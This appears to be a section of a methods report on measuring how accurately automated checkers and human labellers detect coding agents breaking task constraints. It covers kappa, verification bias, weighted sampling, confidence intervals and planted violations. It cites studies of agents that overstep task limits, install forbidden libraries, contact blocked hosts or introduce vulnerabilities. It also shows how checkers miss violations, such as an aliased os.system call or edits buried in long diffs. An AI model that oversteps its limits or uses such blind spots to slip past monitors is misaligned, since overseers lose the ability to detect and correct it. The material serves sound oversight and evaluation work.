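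At least two people should label each run without discussing it, and none of them should have written the checker. SWE-CC's instructions for reviewing checkers allow about five minutes per item and tell raters to stop after two hours, because tired raters drift towards accepting everything. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents by reviewing their full runs, argues that human labels are not an obvious gold standard for long runs. In its developers' informal trials, a language model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. However, the raters in those trials were choosing the better of two runs, and they should disagree less about whether a run meets a narrow constraint.

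### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which both labellers gave the same label. It is a poor guide when one label dominates, because two people who hardly read the runs and mark nearly all of them compliant will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

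Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random.

SWE-CC provides a worked example. Two raters each read the code of 150 checkers and either accepted or rejected it. The counts follow from the totals that Dang and colleagues report:

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater accepts** | 127 | 8 | 135 |
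| **First rater rejects** | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| **Total** | 128 | 22 | 150 |

The raters agreed on 141 of the 150 checkers, or 94.0%. The first accepted 90.0% and the second 85.3%, so by chance both would accept 0.900 × 0.853 = 0.768 of the checkers and both would reject 0.100 × 0.147 = 0.015. Chance agreement is therefore 0.783, and kappa is (0.940 − 0.783) / (1 − 0.783) = 0.72. Kappa is well below 0.94 because the raters agreed much less about faulty checkers. Both rejected only 14 of the 23 checkers that at least one of them rejected.

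The gap between raw agreement and kappa is wider when violations are rare. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 1,000 runs as violations, with 10 runs in common. They agree on 98% of the runs, but kappa is only 0.49. If one person marks five runs and the other marks none, they agree on 99.5% and kappa is zero. This is why *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep the limits of their task, reports kappas near zero alongside high raw agreement. A low kappa on a rare violation may therefore reflect a handful of cases, and readers can judge it only if the researchers publish all four counts from the two-by-two table of the two people's labels.

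A few data-entry errors can also change kappa substantially. In the blind comparison of 60 episodes in *Human Interventions as Labels*, the annotator pressed the wrong key three times. Correcting those entries raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.92, and the paper reports both figures.

Kappa measures how much labellers agree, so it cannot show that their labels are right. Two people who both forget to check the lock file will agree perfectly and miss the same violations.

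### Settling disputes and keeping an "undecidable" label

Once researchers have calculated agreement from the original labels, the labellers can discuss their disagreements. In *ParanoiaEval*, the two experts compared their full records, went back to the run and talked until they reached a consensus. If a dispute is about what the constraint means, researchers should clarify the failure condition and apply the clarification to every run it affects.

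A quicker option is to drop the disputed cases. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, two people labelled 216 runs and agreed on 210. The researchers compared an automated judge with the human labels on those 210 runs only, and the judge matched 202 (96%). Leaving out six runs changes this rate little.

When annotators often disagree, the way a study handles disputed runs can substantially change a checker's measured error rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries set for a job, compared a language-model judge with five human annotators on 100 runs. The annotators were unanimous on 68. The judge cleared 17 of the 26 runs that a majority labelled compliant, a specificity of 65%. On the 11 runs that all five labelled compliant, it cleared 10, or 91%. Eight of its nine false alarms were on runs that one or two annotators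 had also marked as violations. Both figures are useful, but a study that dropped the disputed runs would have reported only the 91%.

Some runs remain undecidable even after discussion, usually because the evidence is missing. When a reader checked the tense of Django commit subjects for SWE-CC, 24 of them began with "set", "reset" or "unset", which look the same in the present and the past. Dang and colleagues left these out of the comparison, which kept guesses out of the gold labels.

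When SWE-CC's raters reviewed checkers, they had to reject any they were unsure about, which makes the acceptance rate conservative. The same rule would work badly for labelling runs, because raters would record every unclear run as a violation, and these could easily outnumber the real violations if those are rare.

Researchers should report the number of undecidable cases with their results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that 15.3% of the failure verdicts it audited were wrong and that another 3.3% were unclear from the available evidence, so the true share of wrong verdicts in that sample is between about 15% and 19%. Researchers can also report a checker's sensitivity as a range. If a checker catches 18 of 20 known violations and passes four undecidable runs, its sensitivity is 90% if all four were compliant and 75% if all four were violations.

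### Auditing the program and auditing its verdicts

The 150 checkers in the kappa example came from an audit of SWE-CC's code, which is different from labelling runs. For each checker, the raters decided whether the code matched the written rule, whether its precondition selected the right items, whether it behaved correctly on test cases, and whether it was exact or approximate. Small projects made up a larger share of the sample than of the benchmark, so Dang and colleagues weighted the results by each project's share of the 823 checkers. The average weighted acceptance rate was 87.2% (95% interval 82.1% to 92.3%), or 83.7% if a checker needs approval from both raters. Most of the remaining faults were in preconditions that selected too many items.

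The 87.2% is a share of checker programs, each counted once however often its rule applies, so it is neither a sensitivity nor a specificity. In a project with 100 checkers, 13 of them faulty, suppose each run triggers 22 rules. If the faulty checkers' rules never apply, all the verdicts could be correct, but if they apply in every run, 13 of every 22 verdicts come from faulty checkers.

The acceptance rate also combines different kinds of fault. A precondition that is too broad can cause false alarms, but it can also select irrelevant work that happens to pass, which makes agents look more compliant than they are. An accepted checker can still give wrong verdicts, because raters could accept approximate checkers if they were labelled as approximate.

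An audit of verdicts starts from the runs instead, as Dang and colleagues did when they compared the verdicts of Django's past-tense checker with a reader's. The checker had 13 misses and one false alarm. The false alarm was on "Doc'd", short for "documented", which was missing from the checker's list of past forms.

The 99.6% agreement could hide a very low sensitivity, because agreement is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

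agreement = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × *Sp*

When prevalence *p* is small, the checker's rate of agreement with the reader depends almost entirely on its specificity. If the 13 missed commits had been the only violations, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the reader on 3,648 commits, one more than the real checker did.

The actual sensitivity is probably much higher than that. Agents obeyed only about 60% to 90% of SWE-CC's commit rules, depending on the setup, so several hundred of the Django commits may well have broken this one. If a tenth of the commits (366) broke it, the sensitivity would be 96%, but the paper does not give the actual number of violations.

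### How wrong labels distort the error rates

Suppose a perfect checker is tested on 1,000 runs, 20 of which broke the constraint. The labeller finds all 20 violations but also wrongly marks 2% of the 980 compliant runs, or about 20 more. The checker flags only the 20 real violations out of about 40 labelled ones, so its sensitivity appears to be about 51%. The same labeller would distort the estimate much less if violations were common. With 200 real violations among the 1,000 runs, the checker's apparent sensitivity would be 93%.

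Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formula. If *a* is the labeller's sensitivity and *b* the labeller's specificity, and the labeller and checker make their errors independently, then:

apparent sensitivity = [*p* × *Se* × *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)(1 − *b*)] / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

The denominator is the share of runs that the labeller marks as violations. In the example, the denominator is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396 and the numerator is 0.02, so the 51% is 0.02 / 0.0396.

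If the labeller instead misses two of the 20 violations and makes no other mistake, the perfect checker still catches all 18 labelled violations. The other two look like false alarms, so its apparent specificity is 99.8%. When violations are rare, wrongly marking compliant runs is therefore much more harmful than overlooking a few violations. Rereading every run marked as a violation guards against wrong marks and takes little time, since there are only about 40 of them. Independent labellers also help. If two people each wrongly mark 2% of compliant runs, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will mark the same compliant run less than once in 1,000 runs.

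Label errors that are independent of the checker's errors make a useful checker look worse or leave its measured rates unchanged, but errors shared by the labeller and the checker can make it look better. Suppose 20 runs break a rule against installing libraries, and in 10 of them the agent removed the library before committing. If the checker and the labeller read only the final manifest, both find only the other 10. The checker then appears to catch every violation, although its true sensitivity is 50%.

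One way to save labelling time is to re-examine only the runs on which the checker and the labeller disagree. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, and many of them reject it because the test under evaluation helps to decide which reference labels change. Subtil and colleagues, however, find it preferable in some scenarios. For a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the labeller who wrongly marks 2% of compliant runs as violations would produce an apparent sensitivity of 48%. If a perfect arbiter then re-read the roughly 69 disagreements, the figure would rise to 90.5%, close to the true 90%. But in the library example, the arbiter would never see the 10 violations that both the checker and the labeller missed, because they agreed on those runs. Re-reading a random sample of the agreements as well might catch some of these cases. Some statistical models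 avoid the need for a perfect arbiter by treating the labeller as another imperfect checker.

### When the gold set is a list of known violations

Security researchers often list known vulnerabilities and leave the rest of the code unlabelled. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, took this approach for VulnBench 2.0, a benchmark of 108 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells one of the tools compared, the static analyser Snyk Code, and one of them is that tool's product owner. Snyk Code found 89 of the listed vulnerabilities. Claude Code's security review, with its strongest settings in the main comparison, found 85, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

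The AI tools also reported problems that were not on the list. Tal and colleagues reviewed 15 groups of these reports, each supported by at least three tool configurations and missing from Snyk Code's output. AI agents examined each group twice, and an author made the final decision. Thirteen were real, and eight were distinct from everything on the list. The researchers set aside one of the eight because Snyk Code had already reported its underlying cause, and they reproduced the other seven on running applications. There may be more, since they did not review problems that only one configuration had reported.

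A correct report of a vulnerability missing from the list counts as a false alarm, so precision measured against the list is a lower bound. Completing the list could raise or lower recall. Adding the seven vulnerabilities would reduce Snyk Code's overall recall from 89 of 108 (82%) to 89 of 115 (77%). That correction would be unfair, because the review looked only at reports that Snyk Code had not made, so it could not add any vulnerabilities that Snyk Code had found. Tal and colleagues kept the original list for their main results.

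Two other choices, which types of problem to count and how to match reports to list entries, had larger effects. Snyk Code's precision was 21% across all its reports (89 of 425 matched the list), but 69% across the types of problem the list covered. Most of the unmatched reports concerned types it did not cover, such as passwords written into the code. With one of its models, OpenAI's scanner Codex Security was credited with 34 vulnerabilities when a report had to point to within two lines of the listed locations, and 80 when naming the right file was enough. Labelling whole runs avoids this difficulty but requires reading all of each run.

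Snyk's interest in the outcome calls for caution, although the authors published their data and the seven extra vulnerabilities count against their own product. They had used Snyk Code to standardise the names of vulnerability types, and five of the applications had appeared in Snyk's product demonstrations. Without those five, Snyk Code still led by 74 to 72. The test may also have favoured some of the AI models, which had helped to plant vulnerabilities on the list and might have found those easier to recognise.

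The Snyk Code team updated a rule after receiving the seven findings, and a new scan then detected one of them. That finding is therefore no longer a fair test of the tool. *ScopeBench* faced the same problem because its first set of labelled runs had been available while its judge was being developed. It added a second sample of 100 runs, which the researchers labelled without seeing the judge's verdicts.

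## Choosing which runs to label and computing the error rates

Labelling runs by hand is slow, so most gold sets cover only some of them. Labelling only the runs that the checker flagged gives its precision but not its sensitivity. This approach is still appealing because there are few flagged runs and each flag points to something a reader can verify.

Verification bias arises when the checker's verdict influences which runs people label. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often order a biopsy or another definitive test only after a worrying screening result. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that giving the definitive test only to people with positive results makes the screening test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. If a gold set contains only flagged runs, every labelled violation is a hit and every labelled compliant run is a false alarm.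 Any checker that caught at least one violation would then score 100% for sensitivity and 0% for specificity.

Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. In another review, 26% of 145 studies had the bias and their authors had not recognised it.

### What reading only the flags can hide

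Dhuri's experiment with rules files shows how much a review of flags can leave out. Code checkers searched 168 finished submissions for eight classes of bug, such as exact comparisons of money amounts, and his blind review judged 31 of their flags to be false alarms. Fourteen were for comparisons of payment identifiers in files that also contained a decimal number. Nine were for other harmless comparisons, five of them between whole numbers of cents. The remaining eight were for database queries that inserted a fixed piece of text, such as a list of columns, and handled every outside value safely. His rules file forbids "string-built queries", so a labeller who applied its wording might have counted these eight as violations.

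Dhuri counted a flag as correct only if it marked a real bug, so the checkers' precision was 0 out of 31. Their sensitivity on these submissions is zero if the code contained any real bug of the eight classes, since they caught none, and undefined if it contained none. Dhuri reports zero real bugs in every arm, but he read only the flagged lines. The checkers also skipped some files because of the words in them. When he ran them without this exemption, they raised 49 flags instead of 31. He did not review the additional flags, which would have been a good place to start looking for misses.

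Dhuri learned more about misses from a separate set of checks on the agents' final messages. These were pattern searches for particular phrases, and most were meant to detect good conduct, such as asking a person before doing something destructive. Their error rates are defined the same way, with the behaviour in place of the violation. In the first review, the worksheet included only messages that a search had matched. He later ran a broader search over the messages that the first one had not matched, found 70 candidates and confirmed 68. He also reviewed 16 hits for one behaviour that the worksheet had left out by mistake, and confirmed 12.

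The table shows three of the behaviours, each of which could occur in 45 runs. The highest possible recall is the value if none of the unread messages showed the behaviour, and the lowest is the value if all of them did.

| Behaviour | Search hits confirmed | Confirmed cases in all | Messages nobody read | Recall of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a person before a destructive action | 7 of 7 | 28 | 16 | 16% to 25% |
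| Pointed out a planted instruction | 16 of 16 | 27 | 18 | 36% to 59% |
| Pointed out a planted package | 12 of 16 | 20 | 19 | 31% to 60% |

The search for agents that asked a person had perfect precision but missed at least three quarters of the cases, partly because its pattern did not match "decision needed from a person". The search for claims that the tests had passed found 97% of confirmed cases (513 of 531). That share is also an upper bound, because messages that matched neither search went unread.

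The misses also changed the comparison between arms. After the first review, agents appeared to have asked a person in 2 of 15 runs with no rules file, 1 of 15 with the real file and 4 of 15 with a neutral one. The final counts were 11, 8 and 9. The search had caught 44% of the cases in the neutral-file arm but only 18% with no file and 13% with the real file, which made the neutral file seem to encourage asking. Dhuri made the later reviews after opening the key that identified the arms, so they were not fully blind. Reading the 53 unread messages counted in the table would have replaced the ranges with exact figures.

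A checker can also pass a careful audit of its flags even though only an argument supports its estimated miss rate. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether coding agents introduce a vulnerability when somebody splits the work into three harmless-looking tickets. For each of the benchmark's 199 ticket sequences, a program attacks the finished application and returns "vulnerable" or "secure". The researchers repeated the attack by hand for 100 "vulnerable" verdicts, 20 from each of the five most common types of weakness, and confirmed all 100. This is strong evidence of high precision for those five types, which account for 80 of the 199 sequences.

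Steinberg and Gal argue that their attack programs do not systematically miss the weakness, because they kept a sequence only if its attack worked on a reference version of the vulnerable code. However, an agent may build the same weakness differently, for example at a web address the attack program never tries. Across the nine agents tested, the programs returned 1,162 "vulnerable" and 583 "secure" verdicts. If a tenth of the "secure" verdicts were wrong, the programs' sensitivity would be about 95%. The audit did not include any "secure" verdicts, so the true sensitivity is unknown.

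### Sampling unflagged runs and weighting the labels

The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged runs as well, and to record each group's sampling rate. If people label one unflagged run in ten, each labelled run counts as ten. This is called inverse-probability weighting, because the weight is one divided by the chance of being selected. Begg and Greenes published the original correction for verification bias in 1983, and for a single checker it amounts to the same calculation.

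Suppose a checker flags 100 of 2,000 runs. People label all 100 flagged runs and find 80 real violations. They also label 190 of the 1,900 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and find 4 violations the checker missed.

| | Runs | Labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations | Estimated compliant runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 100 | 100 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,900 | 190 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 1,860 |
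| **Total** | 2,000 | 290 | 84 | | 120 | 1,880 |

Without weights, the checker seems to have caught 80 of 84 violations, a sensitivity of 95%. With weights, it caught 80 of an estimated 120, or 67%. Specificity rises from 186 out of 206 (90%) to 1,860 out of 1,880 (98.9%). Precision is 80% either way, since it depends only on the flagged runs. In the weighted totals, about 6% of the runs broke the constraint, although the checker flagged 5%.

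In general, let *F* be the number of flagged runs and *U* the number of unflagged runs. Let *a* be the share of labelled flags that are violations, and *b* the share of labelled unflagged runs that are violations. Then:

sensitivity = *F* × *a* / (*F* × *a* + *U* × *b*)

specificity = *U* × (1 − *b*) / (*U* × (1 − *b*) + *F* × (1 − *a*))

The correction can reverse which looks higher, sensitivity or specificity. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine a scan given to 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 prove to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 prove to have the disease. Among the biopsied patients alone, sensitivity is 91% and specificity is 58%. After weighting, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

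The formulas assume that people chose runs at random within each group. If they picked unflagged runs because the transcripts looked suspicious, the sample would contain too many misses and weighting would inflate the estimated total. Choosing short runs to save time could lead to an underestimate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem in medicine. When the test result alone decides which patients get the definitive test, the share of positive results that are correct is unbiased, but it can be biased when other information about the patient also affects the decision. Choosing runs with a random-number generator avoids this problem, provided that nobody replaces a difficult run with an easier one.

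Labellers should also read flagged and unflagged runs equally carefully. They might go through the whole command log of a flagged run to check the reported violation, but only glance at the diff of an unflagged one. Medical researchers call this differential verification. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes estimates of both sensitivity and specificity too high. Mixing the two groups and hiding the checker's verdicts removes this reason to read them differently. Runs on which the checker abstained need a third group with its own sampling rate.

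When there are too many flags to label them all, the flags need sampling and weighting as well. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes an audit that looked for people who appear in both the training and the test images of face-recognition systems. The researchers sorted the flagged matches into six bands by facial similarity. They inspected 10 matches from each band and another 20 from each of the two bands closest to the cut-off, where they expected more mistakes. To estimate overall precision, they multiplied each band's precision by the number of flags in that band, added the results and divided by the total number of flags.

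For a constraint checker, the bands could be rules. If 50 flags were labeled from each rule, a simple average would give a rule with 60 flags as much influence as one with 10,000. The face-recognition audit multiplied its precision by the share of people flagged to estimate the true overlap. This removes false alarms from the estimate but still leaves out any overlap that the audit failed to flag.

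### How uncertain the corrected sensitivity is

The 67% in the example is based on four misses, each counted ten times, so it needs a confidence interval. If the sample had contained three misses, the estimate would have been 73%, and with five it would have been 62%.

The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated from the 4 violations found in 190 labeled unflagged runs, a rate of 2.1%. Its upper limit, about 5.3%, is the rate at which the chance of finding four or fewer violations is 2.5%. Its lower limit, about 0.58%, is the rate at which the chance of finding four or more is 2.5%. Multiplying these limits by the total of 1,900 unflagged runs gives between 11 and 101 missed violations, so sensitivity is between 80/181 (about 44%) and 80/91 (about 88%). Specificity stays at about 98.9% because even 101 misses are few compared with 1,900 unflagged runs.

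The more familiar Wald interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the estimated rate. For the same data, its lower limit is 0.06%, or about one missed violation in 1,900 runs, even though the labellers had already found four. The resulting range for sensitivity, 50% to more than 98%, is too favourable at both ends.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways of calculating intervals for legal document searches, where the retrieved documents correspond to flags. He simulated many searches and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true recall. The worst method treats the labelled violations as a simple random sample of all violations. In the checker example, it would put sensitivity between 57% and 77%. That interval is much too narrow because the 84 labelled violations include every hit but only about a tenth of the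 misses. In simulations modelled on real legal searches, this method's intervals contained the true recall only 70% of the time, compared with 86% for a method based on the normal distribution. The normal method can also give impossible limits, such as an upper limit of 107% on recall for one system in a 2009 evaluation.

Webber recommends a Bayesian simulation, which also works when people have labelled only some of the flags. The program uses the labels to estimate how likely each possible number of violations is among the flagged runs and among the unflagged runs. It then draws a number for each group according to those probabilities, calculates the sensitivity and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In Webber's simulations, such intervals contained the true sensitivity about 95% of the time. A simple version gives about 46% to 85% for the example,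 a little narrower than the exact interval because exact intervals are designed to err on the wide side.

Small samples also tend to overstate sensitivity on average. Webber gives an example with 2,000 retrieved documents and 100,000 unretrieved ones, in which people label 100 from each group. The true recall (sensitivity) is 25%, but the average estimate over repeated samples is 31%. Many samples contain few or no relevant unretrieved documents, and these samples give very high estimates.

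These intervals account only for random sampling error. If labellers overlook violations in the unflagged runs, the true sensitivity could be below the interval's lower bound, no matter how large the sample is.

### When the sample contains no misses

If the 190 unflagged runs had contained no violations, the formula would have given a sensitivity of 100%, even though the other 1,710 runs could still have contained many. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that if *n* cases contain no events, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives the upper 95% confidence limit when *n* is more than 30. It works because a sample of *n* runs contains no violations with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true violation rate, and this probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

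In the example, 3/190 is 1.6%, or 30 missed violations among 1,900 runs. The researchers could claim a sensitivity of at least 73% (80 out of 110), not 100%. This limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is closer to 3.7/*n*, which would lower the 73% to 69%.

Cronin and Vickers found a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no confidence interval. The study tested self-collected swabs for cervical cancer on 435 women. Of these, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no case that the swab had missed. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

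Reporting only the point estimate also encourages small samples. As Webber notes, people who evaluate their own system have a reason to draw a small sample, because it is less likely to contain a miss. Readers should therefore distrust a claim of perfect recall if it comes without the number of unflagged runs that people read.

The rule also works for precision. None of Dhuri's 31 code flags was a real bug, so the precision of similar flags on similar code could be as high as 3/31, or about 10%. This bound assumes that the flags were independent, but many had the same cause.

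### How many runs to label

The rule of three also gives a rough sample size. Let *H* be the number of real violations among the flags, *U* the number of unflagged runs and *S* the sensitivity that the researchers hope to demonstrate. If they find no misses, they need about

*n* = 3 × *U* × *S* / (*H* × (1 − *S*))

labelled runs from the unflagged group. Showing a sensitivity of at least 90% in the example would take about 640 of the 1,900, all of them compliant. The true requirement is nearer 540, because a sample that large covers a substantial part of the group. Even a very good checker could fail this test. If it had missed only two violations in total, a sample of 540 would include at least one of them about half the time.

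The amount of labeling work depends mainly on how many unflagged runs there are for each hit. In Steinberg and Gal's study, with 1,162 "vulnerable" verdicts and 583 "secure" ones, finding no misses in a random sample of 30 "secure" verdicts would have supported a sensitivity of at least 95%. Each of those checks would take longer than confirming a successful attack, because someone would have to try other attacks, but 30 is far fewer than the 100 "vulnerable" verdicts that the researchers repeated by hand.

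Researchers who expect to find some misses can plan for a particular margin of error instead. When all the flags have labels and misses are rare, Webber's variance formula simplifies to roughly

standard error of sensitivity = *Se* × (1 − *Se*) × √((1 − *f*) / *m*)

where *m* is the number of misses in the sample and *f* is the share of unflagged runs that people labelled. In the example, this is 0.67 × 0.33 × √(0.9/4), or about 10.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to plus or minus 10 points, a standard error of about 5, would take roughly 610 labelled runs, of which about 13 would be misses. The number of misses matters far more than the number of labels, and nobody knows it in advance. A pilot sample of a hundred or so unflagged runs gives a first idea of the miss rate and can count towards the final total if its runs were chosen at random.

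For a fixed number of labels, most should usually go to the unflagged runs. Webber tried different ways of dividing 5,000 labels between the retrieved and unretrieved documents in a collection of five million, and found that giving 80% to the unretrieved documents kept the interval for recall close to its narrowest across a range of systems. This division makes the estimate of precision worse, so it suits studies meant mainly to measure misses.

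Sampling can be impractical when violations are very rare. The imaginary dependency checker from the start of this report flagged 67 of 1,000 runs and missed two violations among the other 933. A random sample of 190 of those 933 runs would include neither missed violation about 63% of the time. To find the misses reliably, people would have to read nearly all of the unflagged runs. This is the main reason to plant known violations instead.

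### Using a second checker to look for misses

A second checker that flags runs more readily can make sampling more efficient by showing where the first checker is likely to have missed violations. For a dependency rule, it might flag every run in which the agent used a package installer or edited a manifest. The runs that the first checker passed then form two groups, a small one that the second checker flagged and a large one that it didn't. People sample the flagged group at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for the difference in sampling rates.

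Suppose 40 of the 1,900 unflagged runs are really violations, and the second checker marks 100 runs as suspicious, including 36 of the 40 violations. With the same 190 labels as before, people could label all 100 suspicious runs and 90 of the other 1,800. Over repeated samples, the typical error in the estimated number of misses would fall from about 19 to about 9, and the typical error in sensitivity would fall from about 10 percentage points to about 5.

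The gain is less obvious in any single study. About four samples in five would contain none of the four misses in the quiet group. In that case, the exact interval for 0 in 90 extends to 4.0%, or as many as 72 misses among the 1,800 quiet runs. Sensitivity could then be as low as 43%, which is no better than the 44% from the simple random sample. If the lower limit matters most, more of the labels should go to the quiet group.

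The second checker does not have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes the same design for measuring how much harmful content online platforms miss, using a trained classifier to sort comments into groups. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people assign every label and the sampling within each group is random. At worst, the suspicious group contains no more misses than the quiet one, and the extra labeling in that group is wasted.

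If the checker gives a score, score ranges can guide the choice of runs to label, in place of a second checker. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a search of police crash reports for pregnant victims. People read 407 reports, mostly those the model classified with the least confidence, plus a random sample of those it classified with high confidence. The researchers then weighted each report by the inverse of its chance of selection. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested how much such a design helps. A language model searched notes of interviews with firms for paragraphs about wages, which were a small minority. In each of 1,000 simulations, the researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. The spread of the recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for simple random sampling.

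These designs fail if people label only the suspicious group. Dhuri's broader search of the agents' messages was a second checker of this kind. He read every candidate it found but no messages that both searches had passed over, so his recall figures are only upper bounds.

If researchers also want error rates for the second checker, the correction has to use both checkers' verdicts, because both affected which runs people labelled. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this extension for several medical tests. Two checkers produce four groups of runs: flagged by both, by the first only, by the second only and by neither. The share of violations among the labelled runs in each group is an estimate of the share in the whole group, and adding up the estimated counts across groups gives the two-by-two table for either checker.

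### When several runs share a task

The intervals above assume that runs are independent, but researchers often give the same task to several agents or run one agent on it many times. If a task leads agents to add a library in a way the checker can't detect, the checker may miss the violation in every run of that task. Four misses from one task therefore provide much less information about the checker's sensitivity than four misses from different tasks.

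Dividing the number of labelled runs by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r* gives a rough estimate of how many independent runs would carry the same information. Here *k* is the number of labelled runs per task, and *r* measures how similar runs of the same task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 190 unflagged runs came from 38 tasks with five runs each, and *r* were 0.3, they would be equivalent to about 86 independent runs. Labelling one run from each of many tasks is therefore better than labelling many runs from a few.

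A more flexible method is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks. For a study with 100 tasks, each resample draws 100 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the labelled runs of each task drawn, with their weights. The sensitivity is calculated for each of several thousand resamples, and the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. If all four misses in the example came from a single task, about 37% of the resamples would leave that task out and give a sensitivity of 100%. The interval would be wide, correctly reflecting how much the estimate depends on that task.

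Resampling whole repositories can change a study's conclusion. Dhuri tested the prediction that agents follow the rules file less closely as they work by measuring the change in new checker flags per 100 added lines between the first and third steps. The average increase was 2.18. When he resampled individual sequences of steps, the interval ran from 0.11 to 4.93, which would have supported the prediction. When he resampled whole repositories, it ran from −0.08 to 4.96, which includes zero. He had chosen the second method before the experiment and reported the result as inconclusive.

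The bootstrap cannot replace the rule of three when the sample has no misses, because every resample will also have none and the interval will shrink to a single point. Dhuri had the same problem when he compared submissions made with and without the rules file. Both submissions in all 56 pairs had zero real bugs, so resampling gave an interval from 0.00 to 0.00. He had decided in advance to class such a result as inconclusive, so he did not treat it as proof that the file had no effect.

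## Planting known violations to measure recall

When violations are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to give a useful estimate of recall. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested language-model programs, called scanners, that search agents' transcripts for four kinds of benchmark flaw. They aimed for 100 confirmed examples and calculated that people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contained the flaw, or about 5,000 if 2% did. Although they deliberately chose many transcripts that the scanners had flagged, their reviewers confirmed only 62 examples of one flaw and 10 to 20 of each of the others.

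Planting violations avoids this search. Researchers copy a compliant run, put a violation into the copy and see whether the checker flags it. They can plant as many violations as they need. Recall is the share of planted violations that the checker flags. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers put small faults into copies of a program, called mutants, to find out how many of the faults its tests catch.

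### The procedure

1. Collect runs that people have confirmed as compliant. If a run already breaks the rule, a flag on its altered copy proves nothing.
2. List the ways an agent could break the constraint, such as a direct call, a call under another name and a call inside a helper function. Each way is one type of violation. The list should come from the constraint and from real violations, because a list based on the checker's code will contain only the cases its writer thought of.
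3. For each type, find the places where such a violation could go and choose some at random. People who pick places by hand tend to pick short, tidy files.
4. Insert one violation into a fresh copy of the run. If a copy contains two, a flag for one can hide a miss on the other.
5. Confirm the breach with evidence that the checker does not use, and confirm that nothing else changed. Discard any plant that fails either test before running the checker.
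6. Run the checker on the original and on the altered copy. Count a detection only if the flag is new and points to the plant. Otherwise, a checker that flags 5% of compliant runs will get credit for some plants it missed.
7. Report the number of plants and the number of detections for each type.

### One plant for each kind of checker

For a static-analysis checker, suppose the constraint forbids `os.system`, a Python function that runs a shell command. A compliant file runs `git status` through the permitted function `subprocess.run`. The plant replaces that line with a call to the forbidden function under another name (an alias):

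```python
from os import system as run_cmd
run_cmd("git status")
```

A checker that looks only for calls written as `os.system` will miss a call made through the alias `run_cmd`. Researchers can confirm the violation by replacing `os.system` with a stand-in that records each call, then loading the file and running the line. The stand-in should record one call from the altered file and none from the original, and the project's tests should give the same results as before. A second plant in the same place, written as `os.system("git status")`, shows whether the alias caused the miss. Researchers should also include a compliant version in which `run_cmd` names a harmless function from the project.

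For a diff-based checker, suppose the constraint protects `deploy/production.yml`, and a compliant run renamed a function across 60 other files. The planted violation changes one number in the protected file, such as a timeout. Comparing the planted submission with the base confirms that the protected file changed, and comparing it with the compliant submission confirms that nothing else did. A checker might miss the edit because it skips configuration files or because it reads only the first part of a long diff. Repeating the plant in diffs of 2, 60 and 600 files distinguishes these causes, since a checker that skips configuration files will miss the edit in all three. The compliant version makes the same edit in `docs/examples/production.yml`, which the constraint does not protect.

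For a monitoring checker, the violation has to happen while the monitor is recording. Researchers can replay the commands of a compliant run in a new sandbox and add one that violates the constraint. Suppose the constraint allows contact only with a package mirror. The researchers start two small web servers inside the sandbox, one as the mirror and one as a disallowed host named `blocked.test`. A script sends `blocked.test` a single request containing a unique code, and no traffic leaves the sandbox. That server's log confirms that the request arrived. If a gate blocks the request, as in some of Dhuri's runs, the gate's log has to provide the confirmation instead.

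One violating version sends the request to `blocked.test` from the shell, and another sends it from a program that the test suite starts. Together they show whether the monitor covers both routes. One compliant version sends the same request to the mirror, and another writes the address of `blocked.test` into a file without contacting the host.

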